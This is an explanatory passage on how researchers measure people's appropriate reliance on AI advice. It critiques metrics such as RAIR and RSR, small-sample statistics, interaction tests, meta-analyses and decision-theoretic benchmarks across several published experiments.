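| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Right before the advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Right after the advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |
| Switched to wrong advice (100% − RSR) | 28.13% | 30.55% |
| Gap between switching to right and to wrong advice | 1.46 points | 8.32 points |

The last two rows aren't in the paper, but they follow from RAIR and RSR. The gap is small in both groups, and the high RSR mostly reflects how rarely people switched.

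The rise in RAIR had a p-value of 0.05, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 20 if the highlights had no effect. The fall in RSR had a p-value of 0.54, which Schemmer and colleagues took to mean that people weren't simply accepting more advice. But their test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in RSR of about −10 to +5 points. This is the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, so RSR could have fallen by as much as RAIR rose.

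A smaller pretest by the same team had suggested that explanations lowered RSR. The researchers point out that the effect wasn't significant in the larger experiment, but RSR fell there too, so the result hardly contradicts the pretest.

The gap between the two switching rates grew by 6.9 points. The paper doesn't test whether this increase is statistically significant, but we can estimate whether it is. If RAIR and RSR varied independently from person to person, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 6 points, and the increase would be well within the range of chance. People who switch readily tend to have a high RAIR and a low RSR, which lowers the standard error somewhat, but the correlation between the two scores would have to be about −0.7 for the increase to be significant.

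The best evidence for the highlights is that people who saw them gained 2.45 points in accuracy after the advice, while the others lost 1.56, a significant difference (p = 0.02). The AI was right half the time, so nobody could expect to gain by simply deferring to it. But about 1.7 points of the 4-point difference arose because the highlights group started lower, and the two groups' final scores didn't differ significantly.

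Schemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement in accuracy to the higher RAIR. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the switching rates can account for only about 2 of the 4 points. The rest may come from people changing answers that the AI had confirmed, which neither score includes, or from averaging over participants who supplied different numbers of cases.

The group with highlights scored higher than both the AI (50%) and their own first answers, but the improvement on their first answers wasn't significant, so the researchers concluded that people hadn't reached complementary performance. They would have been much further from it with the real system. If people had switched at the same rates with an AI that was right 86% of the time, they would have scored about 65% without highlights and 67% with them, while accepting every verdict would have given 86%.

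Average trust was almost the same in both groups. Within them, however, people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, and both relationships were significant at the 0.01 level. People with more trust therefore tended to accept more of the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct.

### Too few cases per person

A participant who judges 16 reviews and gets 55% right alone provides, on average, 3.6 cases for RAIR and 4.4 for RSR. With so few cases, luck has a large effect on a person's score. Someone whose true rate of switching to right advice is 30% has about a 24% chance of never switching in four cases, and about a 35% chance of switching in at least two, which would give a RAIR of 50% or more.

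The logic experiment by He and colleagues had even fewer cases. Each batch contained six questions, and the AI was wrong on two, so a person's RSR for a batch could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. In the groups they compared on the first batch, the standard deviation of RSR was 0.43 to 0.47, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1.

Gaole He and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations, which highlighted the parts of the text that mattered most to the AI. They calculated that they needed 244 people to detect a moderate effect and ended up with 249. But for RSR, a moderate effect between two halves of the sample is about 22 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 10 points, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to include the explanations.

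Some participants' scores are undefined. For example, a participant who was never wrong when the AI was right has a RAIR of zero divided by zero. Casolin and colleagues, who asked people to identify birds in 12 photographs, set such scores to 50%. They reasoned that a person with no relevant cases is as likely to rely on the AI as on themselves.

How likely someone is to have an undefined score depends on their skill, though. The AI was right about seven of the birds. Someone who identifies 60% of birds correctly alone has a 3% chance of getting all seven right and so having no RAIR, but for someone who identifies 90%, the chance is 48%. Leaving these people out removes many of the best participants from RAIR and many of the worst from RSR. Setting their scores to 50% keeps them in, but brings the group averages closer together and can hide a real difference.

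Researchers could instead pool everyone's cases and compute a single ratio, but this gives more weight to people with more cases. In an example from Casolin and colleagues, one participant starts with one wrong answer and rejects the AI's correction, while another starts with two wrong answers and accepts both corrections. The pooled RAIR is 67%, while the average of their individual scores is 50%.

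Small counts can also mislead researchers who sort people by their results. He et al. compared participants' estimates of their own scores on the first six questions with their actual scores, then gave some of them a tutorial that revealed their mistakes. Afterwards, the accuracy of people who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%, and their RSR fell from 0.72 to 0.30. People who had overestimated themselves improved from 46% to 51%, and their RSR rose from 0.29 to 0.52. They concluded that the tutorial can help overconfident people and hurt those who underestimate themselves.

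A useless tutorial could have produced much the same pattern. Lucky guessers are more likely to have underestimated their score, and unlucky guessers to have overestimated it. Since luck doesn't carry over to the next six questions, both groups' scores would move towards the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Sorting the participants who had no tutorial in the same way would show whether their scores moved as much, but this analysis included only the 87 participants who had misjudged their score and taken the tutorial.

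### Decisions that aren't independent

The 199 participants in the hotel-review experiment disagreed with the AI about 1,600 times in all. Responses from the same participant are correlated, because a stubborn person will refuse to switch again and again. Eight refusals from one person therefore tell us less about people in general than one refusal from each of eight people. A test that treats all 1,600 responses as independent will produce p-values that are too small.

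Averaging each person's decisions into one score avoids that mistake, but it doesn't account for how few photographs the study used. All 274 participants in the bird experiment saw the same 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about five, so RSR in every group depends on those five. If one of them came with an unusually convincing explanation, RSR would fall for everyone who saw it, and the fall could look significant even though explanations of other mistakes would have done no harm. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because they would judge the same five photographs.

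### Testing whether an explanation improves discrimination

The direct test of whether an explanation improved reliance is the interaction between explanation and advice correctness, meaning whether the explanation affected switching more when the advice was right than when it was wrong. Researchers often test RAIR and RSR separately instead, and conclude that the explanation improved reliance because one changed significantly and the other didn't. But the two changes may not differ significantly from each other.

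A mixed-effects logistic regression tests the interaction while allowing for differences between people and between items. Each row of data is one case in which the person's first answer disagreed with the AI:

log-odds of switching = b₀ + b₁ × explanation + b₂ × correct + b₃ × explanation × correct + person + item

"Explanation" is 1 if the person saw an explanation and 0 otherwise, and "correct" is 1 if the advice was right and 0 otherwise. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 1.10 for 75% and −1.10 for 25%. The last two terms let the tendency to switch vary between people and between items.

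The coefficient b₁ measures the explanation's effect on switching to wrong advice, and b₃ measures how much larger its effect was on switching to right advice. The table shows the model applied to the three groups in the worked example, where the persuasive explanation was equally convincing whether the advice was right or wrong.

| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
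|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| b₁ (more switching to wrong advice) | – | 1.10 | 0 |
| b₃ (better discrimination) | – | 0 | 1.10 |

The persuasive explanation has a large b₁ and a b₃ of zero, while the informative explanation has a b₁ of zero and a large b₃. For the hotel reviews, the published averages imply a b₁ of about 0.12 and a b₃ of about 0.30. Checking whether that b₃ is more than noise would require fitting the model to the individual decisions.

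The model avoids undefined ratios because a participant who was never wrong when the AI was right contributes no rows for those cases. It should also let the effect of the explanation vary from item to item, since an explanation may reveal the AI's mistake about one bird but hide its mistake about another. Otherwise, the model will overstate the certainty that the result applies to new photographs. With only five wrong answers in the sample, the interval may be very wide.

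The log-odds scale can give a different answer from percentage points when rates are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an explanation raises switching to right advice from 50% to 55% and switching to wrong advice from 5% to 10%. Both rates rise by five points, so RAIR + RSR − 1 stays the same, but b₃ is about −0.55 because the odds of switching to wrong advice more than doubled. Researchers should therefore convert the model's results into percentages and publish them alongside the log-odds.

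### Reporting a result that isn't significant

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its different kinds of input into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate recommendation for each kind. The interaction between explanation and correctness of the advice was 0.143 (standard error 0.165, p = 0.387). The paper reports that the effect of explanations on adherence did not differ between right and wrong advice.

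The 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.47, so explanations may have made discrimination slightly worse or noticeably better. "We found no clear difference" would have been more accurate. The paper also concludes that the gain came without measurably reducing how often people overrode wrong advice. If adherence means following the AI, the lack of an interaction is poor support for this, because the interaction would also be zero if explanations made people follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount. The relevant figure is b₁, with its interval.

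To claim that an explanation did no harm, researchers need an equivalence test on RSR, like the one that compared satisfaction ratings in the pension experiment. Suppose they decided in advance to ignore changes of up to five points in either direction. The hotel-review experiment would fail the test, because its data are compatible with a fall of nine or ten points. If scores varied as much as they did in that experiment and there was no true change, a study would need about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of passing. Collecting more cases from each person would reduce that number.

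The number of tests also affects how strict the significance threshold should be. He et al. had four hypotheses, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four and counted only p-values below 0.0125 as significant. Schemmer et al. tested eight relationships in a single model and counted some as supported at a threshold of 0.1, including the effect of highlights on RAIR. That result is promising but should be replicated before anyone builds on it.

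### Studies in which the scores moved in opposite directions

In the bird experiment, Casolin and colleagues compared advice alone with advice plus one of three kinds of explanation. One group saw the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI, another saw two similar photographs from its training data, and another saw the similar photographs with the influential parts marked. The AI was right 58% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The last row isn't in the paper.

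| | Advice alone | Highlights | Similar photographs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| RSR | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Right before the advice | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Right after the advice | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The similar photographs raised RAIR by 8 points compared with advice alone, and lowered RSR by almost 10. Casolin and colleagues describe this as more appropriate reliance on the AI and less appropriate reliance on oneself. A simpler description is that people accepted more of the AI's suggestions, right and wrong. None of the explanations improved discrimination on these figures, and people who saw advice alone scored highest.

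The differences are less certain than the averages suggest. The two groups that saw similar photographs had a significantly lower RSR than the group with advice alone, by somewhere between 1 and 25 points. Their RAIR was significantly higher than that of people who saw highlights, but the researchers don't report a significant difference compared with advice alone. The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and chose the comparisons after seeing the data.

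All four groups scored higher than both the AI and their own first answers, so on average they reached complementary performance. Even the people who saw no explanation did so, and researchers who left out such a group might have credited the explanations with the improvement.

Similar photographs probably misled people because a wrong suggestion came with pictures of a bird that looked like the one in question. In a second task, participants guessed what the AI would answer for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong, people guessed its answer about 34 points better with good examples than with good highlights. They could tell which bird the AI would name, but not that it was wrong. In the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, similar photographs exposed errors because most people know that churros aren't fries, but few of them could tell two similar bird species apart.

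*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* (Walter, 2024) reports the reverse pattern in an image-classification experiment with 126 people. Explanations shown with the AI's confidence scores raised RSR and lowered RAIR, so people resisted more wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. Discrimination improved only if RSR rose more than RAIR fell. Because the explanations and scores were shown together, we can't tell which made people more cautious. A low score could do that on its own.

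The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, one score rose and the other fell, as happens when people become more or less willing to accept advice in general. Showing similar photographs of birds made people more willing, and Walter's explanations with confidence scores made them less willing. Which change is better depends on the AI's accuracy and how harmful each kind of mistake is, so neither result shows that explanations are good or bad in general.

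Persuasive explanations also seem to increase acceptance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. Average accuracy didn't improve, and people took longer to decide, with more variation in their decision times.

### What the studies show together

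Before their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues tabulated five earlier studies of explanations and appropriate reliance. Explanations that showed which features had influenced an individual answer improved appropriate reliance in two studies, reduced it in two and had no effect in one. The studies measured reliance differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Raees and Papangelis's results are just as mixed. Across the 22 studies they reviewed, they count seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative ones and six with no explicit effect. The interventions that helped included making people think before accepting advice and giving them a second opinion. They mostly list examples, highlighted features and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect, and explanations that set out a logical deduction as having a positive one.

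A tally like this counts a small study as much as a large one, and it can't distinguish a lack of effect from too few cases to find one. Its negative column also includes task difficulty and people's poor first impressions of the AI, which are circumstances rather than attempts to help.

A meta-analysis combines the sizes of the effects found in several studies. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) did this for 27 articles on explainable AI ("XAI") in which people chose between fixed options. Across comparisons with a total of 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance only slightly over AI advice alone. The gain didn't differ significantly between highlighted features, examples and explanations of what would have changed the AI's answer. Gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true benefit may be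 even smaller.

The newest meta-analysis covers generative AI, such as chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the studies, and the October 2026 run produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, which means an average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

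Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the experiments being compared also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and say it can't establish causes. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each step, although a second AI agent audited more. People gained most when the AI was better than they were, and an explanation can then help just by persuading them to defer to the AI.

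Both meta-analyses measure performance rather than reliance, so neither can separate better judgement of the AI's advice from greater willingness to accept it.

Most of these experiments may also give people too little chance to learn from the explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 370 conditions from 74 studies and suggests that people and AI perform better together when people get explanations and also learn whether their answers were right. In the hotel-review experiment, participants got feedback only on the two practice reviews, so they had little chance to learn which highlights tended to accompany a wrong verdict. However, the 74 studies did not assign people to receive feedback in order to test this idea, and the paper calls for experiments that do.

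### Checking a claim that an explanation improved reliance

- Did a comparison group see the same advice without the explanation? If the explanation came with something else, such as a confidence score, the study can't say which of them worked.
- What happened to both RAIR and RSR? If one rose and the other fell by about as much, people probably became more or less accepting of advice in general.
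- Did the researchers test the interaction between explanation and correctness? One significant score and one non-significant score don't amount to a test of discrimination.
- How many wrong answers did the AI give, and how many relevant cases did each person supply? Five wrong answers can't represent all the mistakes an AI might make, however many people see them.
- If the paper says that a score "did not change", what is the confidence interval? A fall of 10 points is not harmless because it missed significance.
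- How accurate was the AI in the experiment, and how accurate is it in use? Compare people's likely score at the real accuracy with the score for accepting every answer.
- How many outcomes, subgroups and comparisons did the researchers try, and which did they choose before seeing the data?

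## Comparing users with the best achievable decisions

Researchers who use RAIR and RSR judge each decision by its outcome, which can be unfair to the person who made it. Someone who sensibly follows an AI that is nearly always right still counts as over-relying when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that researchers should instead ask whether people chose well given what they could know.

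### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which reliance is appropriate if people accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

Critics object to grading reliance by outcome for two reasons. First, nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. By that standard, a patient who went to the best doctor in the world would have chosen inappropriately if the treatment happened to fail. Second, identical decisions can get opposite grades. Suppose two loan applicants look the same on paper, the AI predicts that both will repay, and the loan officer accepts both predictions. If one borrower defaults, the officer has relied on the AI appropriately once and over-relied once.

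All three sets of labels that Raees and Papangelis compare depend on outcomes, so the objection applies to most published work on appropriate reliance. It matters less for comparisons between explanations. If two groups judge the same reviews, bad luck affects both equally and can't explain why one group accepts twice as many wrong verdicts as the other. The objection matters more when a researcher finds that people accepted a quarter of the wrong verdicts and concludes that they should have caught them all.

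A difficulty specific to strategy-graded reliance is deciding what information people should base their expectations on. If they know only the AI's track record, the best they can do is always follow whichever is more accurate, the AI or themselves. They can do better if they also know details of the case. For example, photographers know that automatic exposure usually works but fails in snow, so they override it there. The AI's answer can also help, since a user who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones. Fok and Weld doubt that explanations usually add much to this information.

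They also object that people can have good reliance scores and still get poor results. Working alone, Avery can label 80% of a set of images correctly and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see immediately whether it is right. They accept its right answers and otherwise work alone, so Avery can expect to score 82% and Blake 55%, although both have a perfect RAIR and RSR. Avery and Blake do use the advice equally well, so this isn't really a flaw in the scores, but it is a good reason to report accuracy too.

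### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their clearest example, an AI decides whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and draws the route if it finds one. Finding a route can take a long time, but following a drawn line is quick, so a person can easily see if the line runs through a wall, though they still won't know whether another route exists.

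A small change to the question can make the same explanation nearly useless. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them doesn't help much, because the person would have to find the other two routes to compare. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would solve this.

Highlighted words rarely let a reader check the AI's answer. In one of their examples, a film review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels it positive and highlights the opening. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but a reader who looks only at them will agree with the wrong answer. If the question is where Einstein was born, however, highlighting "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia lets the reader verify the answer.

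Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies to support the argument. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't let people verify the AI's answer, and people using the AI didn't outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five, the explanations let people verify the answer, and people using the AI outperformed both. In the other three, people using the AI outperformed both without being able to verify the answer, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

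This split fits the theory perfectly but is a weak test of it, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published. The successes also come from tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, which differ from predicting crime or loan defaults in ways other than their explanations.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, disagree that explanations have to be verifiable. Even a statement of the AI's overall accuracy can help people decide how much weight to give their own judgement, though it doesn't help them verify any answer. An explanation can also be useful if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. This seems right, but Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

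### Finding the best achievable score

To grade a strategy, we need to know how well the best strategy would have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* gives a way to calculate this. It starts from a contradiction in earlier studies. People with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But most of the points they lose come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

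The framework treats the person's own answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and a decision-maker picks one of them. Suppose the 200 cases in the example are hotel reviews, and that 50 of the 92 disagreements between the AI and the person are about short reviews. The AI is right in 44 of those 50. The other 42 disagreements are about long reviews, and the AI is right in only 12 of them. Participants can see how long a review is, but they may not know that length matters.

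**Reliance level.** This is how often the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

It is the same as the switch fraction.

**Rational baseline.** This is the score from always following whichever is more accurate overall:

R₀ = max(average score of the AI, average score of the person)

Here it is 70%, the AI's own score.

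**Rational benchmark.** This is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case, knows how likely each answer is to be right in cases like it, and picks the better one:

R = average over cases of max(expected score of the AI's answer, expected score of the person's answer)

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on short reviews and the person on long ones. They get 84 + 44 + 30 = 158 answers right, or 79%. They choose the AI in 50 of the 92 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 54%.

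**Value of rational complementation.** This is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case instead of always following the AI:

Δ = R − R₀ = 79% − 70% = 9 points

Even the ideal decision-maker gets 18 of the 92 disagreements wrong, accepting six wrong answers from the AI and rejecting 12 right ones, for an RAIR of 0.79 and an RSR of 0.83. The group with the informative explanation got 23 wrong, only five more than the minimum anyone could expect, but grading by outcome counts all 23 against them.

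### Splitting the shortfall into two losses

A group can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these, the framework adds a mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ, which is the best possible score for someone who has to keep the group's reliance level. This person ranks the disagreements by how much likelier the AI is to be right than the person, and accepts the AI's answers from the top of the list until they reach that level. If B is the group's actual score:

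reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ

With advice alone, people switched 37 times. The best use of 37 switches is to make them all on short reviews, which would give about 148 right answers, or 74.1%, compared with the group's actual score of 69.5%.

| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (ideal: 54%) | 40% | 65% | 55% |
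| Best score at that level | 74.1% | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| Actual score | 69.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Reliance loss | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

With advice alone, the two losses add up to more than 1 because the group did worse than the baseline. The group relied on the advice too little, although the older measures, with 55% over-reliance and only 20% under-reliance, suggested that it relied too much. With the persuasive explanation, people relied on the advice more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance less than relying too little had with advice alone. They improved only because they accepted more advice, and their discrimination loss was slightly higher than with advice alone. The informative explanation reduced both losses.

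A small discrimination loss doesn't prove that people can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts everything has a reliance loss of 1 but a discrimination loss of zero, because nobody who accepts everything could do better. Researchers therefore need to report the reliance level with the losses, and RAIR and RSR are still worth reporting.

### Estimating the benchmark from real data

In a real experiment, researchers don't know in advance that the length of a review matters. They have to estimate from the data how likely each answer is to be right in each case, and most cases are unique. The framework uses two estimates, one too high and one too low.

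To calculate the upper bound, researchers treat their data as if it covered every possible case. If each review appears only once, the ideal decision-maker knows whether the person or the AI was right about it. In the example, this decision-maker would settle all 92 disagreements correctly and score 88%.

For the lower bound, researchers group similar cases with a standard clustering method and tell the ideal decision-maker only how often the AI and the person are right in each group. Grouping discards information, so it can only lower the score, unless the groups are so small that they reflect chance patterns in the data. To prevent that, researchers calculate the score on one random part of the data, check it on the rest, and choose a number of groups that gives a high score without a large gap between the two parts. They repeat every calculation on random resamples of the data to show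 how uncertain the results are.

The choice of bound can change the diagnosis. With the upper bound, the gap in the example doubles to 18 points, and the discrimination loss rises from 0.25 to 0.50 with the informative explanation and from 0.54 to 0.78 with the persuasive one. The extra loss comes from errors that nobody could have spotted, which is the problem the framework was supposed to solve. If the two bounds lead to different conclusions, the data can't support either.

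### Reviews and law-school questions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* reports an experiment designed to give people a fair chance of beating the AI. The researchers measured how accurate people were when working alone, then chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test.

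| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 566 | 552 | 508 |
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone (pilot) | 87% | 85% | 67% |

After screening, about 100 people remained in each group. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw explanations. Some saw an argument for the AI's answer, some saw arguments for its two most likely answers, and others saw the second argument only when the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, the arguments were highlighted words or phrases, chosen by software or by one of the researchers. For the law questions, they were one or two written sentences, because the researchers found no software that could write reasonable ones.

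Participants learned after each item whether they were right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than both the AI and people alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone in the same experiment. Adding an argument for the AI's answer made no significant difference (88%, p = 0.24), and neither did any other explanation on any task. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so people did better on items the AI got right and worse by about as much on items it got wrong.

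Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an argument for its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suspect that most people found the AI's mistakes on books obvious and learned to ignore it. About 30% of the participants whose comments they analysed said they had mostly ignored the AI on books, compared with 11% on the law questions.

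The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one. Participants rated arguments picked by a researcher as more useful, but their accuracy was no better with them.

Every group that received AI advice also saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment shows what explanations add to advice with a confidence score, not to advice alone. Participants saw the advice from the start and never recorded a first answer, so the conclusion about acceptance comes from comparing groups.

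### What the reanalysis found

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies its method to the law-school questions. People beat the rational baseline in every group, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over it. They followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the original researchers suspected. This over-reliance lowered their performance very little, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Explanations didn't significantly reduce the loss from over-reliance or the discrimination loss.

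If that is right, telling people to trust the AI a little less would hardly have helped, because they needed to know which answers to doubt. The paper suggests that explanations should include information about when the AI tends to be right, as well as how it reached its answer.

One reason to be careful about the size of the discrimination loss is that the framework requires each person's own answer, which these participants never gave. The reanalysis instead models that answer as a draw from the answers people give to the same question, presumably when working alone, so it can't show who changed their mind.

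The other problem is that there were only 20 questions. The ideal decision-maker sees the question and both answers, and can use 100 people's responses to learn how often the AI is right on that question, which is nearly the same as having the answer key. The lower bound led to the same conclusions, but it doesn't solve this problem. A random split of the responses would put the same 20 questions in both parts, so it wouldn't show whether the benchmark works for other questions. Holding out whole questions would be a better test.

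Guo and colleagues reanalysed the beer and book reviews. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. They contained almost no information about the right answer that wasn't already reflected in people's own decisions, so people had little to gain from them. The researchers argue that a pilot without explanations would have revealed this before the full experiment.

### Fake reviews and predictions of re-arrest

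In Lai and Tan's (2019) experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI about 75%. In the reanalysis, the ideal decision-maker did only marginally better than always following the AI, because people's own verdicts added little. Complementary performance was therefore almost impossible, however good the explanations were.

People who saw which words influenced the AI and people who were told its accuracy had similar reliance losses, but those told its accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. This is surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review, so it couldn't show which verdicts were wrong. It may have helped people judge when to prefer their own opinion. Both losses are shares of Δ, so when Δ is close to zero, small differences in score become large differences in loss.

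In this experiment, Guo and colleagues compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's verdict. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The random highlights were in effect a placebic explanation, so most of the benefit probably came from people deferring more to an AI that was much more accurate than they were.

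The last reanalysis covers an earlier experiment in which Fogliato and two colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. In the main reanalysis, people who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss. This would fit the idea that deciding first affects how often people accept the AI's predictions but not how well they choose which ones to accept. But in an appendix that uses the lower bound, people who predicted first had the larger reliance loss, even though the appendix describes the conclusions as the same. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether deciding first helps.

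### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark doesn't depend on the explanation at all. Guo and colleagues prove that if an explanation is calculated from the AI's input and answer, an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from it:

P(truth | input, answer, explanation) = P(truth | input, answer)

The ideal reasoner could have worked out the explanation themselves, so seeing it doesn't change their estimate of the truth. If they can see everything the AI saw, the AI's answer doesn't help them either.

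Real people gain from explanations because they aren't ideal reasoners. They may find it too much work to extract the information from a long review or an X-ray, or they may believe the right thing and still choose badly. The benchmark shows how much an explanation could help, but only an experiment can show whether it does. The proof also assumes the user has the AI's input. If the user doesn't, an explanation can help even an ideal reasoner, for example by mentioning a blood test the doctor hasn't seen.

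People may also have information the AI lacks, like the guest who has stayed at the hotel. Researchers can check for this by giving the ideal decision-maker both the AI's input and people's unaided decisions. If the score goes up, those decisions contained extra information, and the higher score is the right benchmark. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies a similar idea to choosing an AI, and reports that people improved more over working alone when the model had more information that they lacked.

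The 2024 framework is also limited to a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. If the informative explanation had also led people to correct six of the 24 cases in which both were wrong, they would have scored 79.5%, above the supposed maximum of 79%. The paper introducing the framework acknowledges that it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle on something in between. The same problem arises in any task where a person can reach a third answer.

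### When some errors cost more than others

So far the benchmark has counted every error equally. Suppose the 200 cases are scans and, as in the earlier example of the two radiologists, missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that the radiologist sees a tumour and the AI doesn't in the 50 disagreements where the AI is right 44 times, and that the AI sees a tumour and the radiologist doesn't in the other 42, where the AI is right 12 times.

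The strategy that was best for the hotel reviews now misses 18 tumours, which does as much harm as 180 false alarms. The ideal radiologist instead reports a tumour whenever its probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The probability is 12% in the 50 cases and 29% in the 42, so all of them are reported. This causes 74 false alarms and misses no tumours.

This radiologist rejects the AI's advice in the group of cases where the advice is right 88% of the time, and accepts it in the group where it is right 29% of the time. Their RAIR is 0.21 and their RSR is 0.17, which would make them look much worse than someone who switched at random. The framework can handle the change, because researchers can replace accuracy with any other score.

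Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using F-scores, which can be weighted to treat accepting wrong advice as worse than rejecting correct advice, or the reverse. The first weighting suits tasks where accepting a machine's error is worse than making one's own. Weighting doesn't help the radiologist, who can miss a tumour either by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice.

Researchers often don't know exactly how much weight to give each kind of error. Doctors, for example, may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. When the weights are uncertain, Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the potential gain across the whole range of possible weights and reporting the smallest. If even the smallest gain is large, there is room for improvement whatever the weights are.

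### When beating both the person and the AI is the wrong goal

Complementary performance is a sensible goal when the AI and the person are about equally good and make different mistakes. It becomes very hard to reach when the AI is much better. In a yes-or-no task, Schoeffer and colleagues show that people can beat the AI only if they accept more than this share of its advice:

minimum acceptance = 2 × AI's accuracy − 100%

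To match the accuracy of an AI that is right 70% of the time, a user must accept at least 40% of its verdicts. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the minimum is 80%, because someone who rejects more than 20 verdicts in 100 must be rejecting more right ones than wrong ones. At 99% accuracy, the minimum is 98%. A user who doesn't know how accurate the AI is has little chance of accepting that many verdicts while rejecting the few that are wrong.

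Where the law requires a person to make the decision and the AI is far better, Fok and Weld suggest that matching the AI may be enough. An explanation could then help just by persuading people to accept the AI's answers. But they also call it naive to think that accepting answers out of blind trust is meaningful oversight. If the person is there to catch rare, serious errors, the experiment should measure how many they catch, because catching them barely changes average accuracy.

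The right comparison also depends on the available alternatives. If the AI isn't allowed to decide alone, its solo score is useful for judging how much room there is to improve, but the practical question is whether people do better with its advice than without it. In the fake-review experiment, people didn't beat the AI, but they did over 20 points better with its advice than without it. An explanation can also be worthwhile if it saves time. Some participants in the beer and book experiments used the highlights to read faster, and a company might be happy with the same accuracy at a lower cost.

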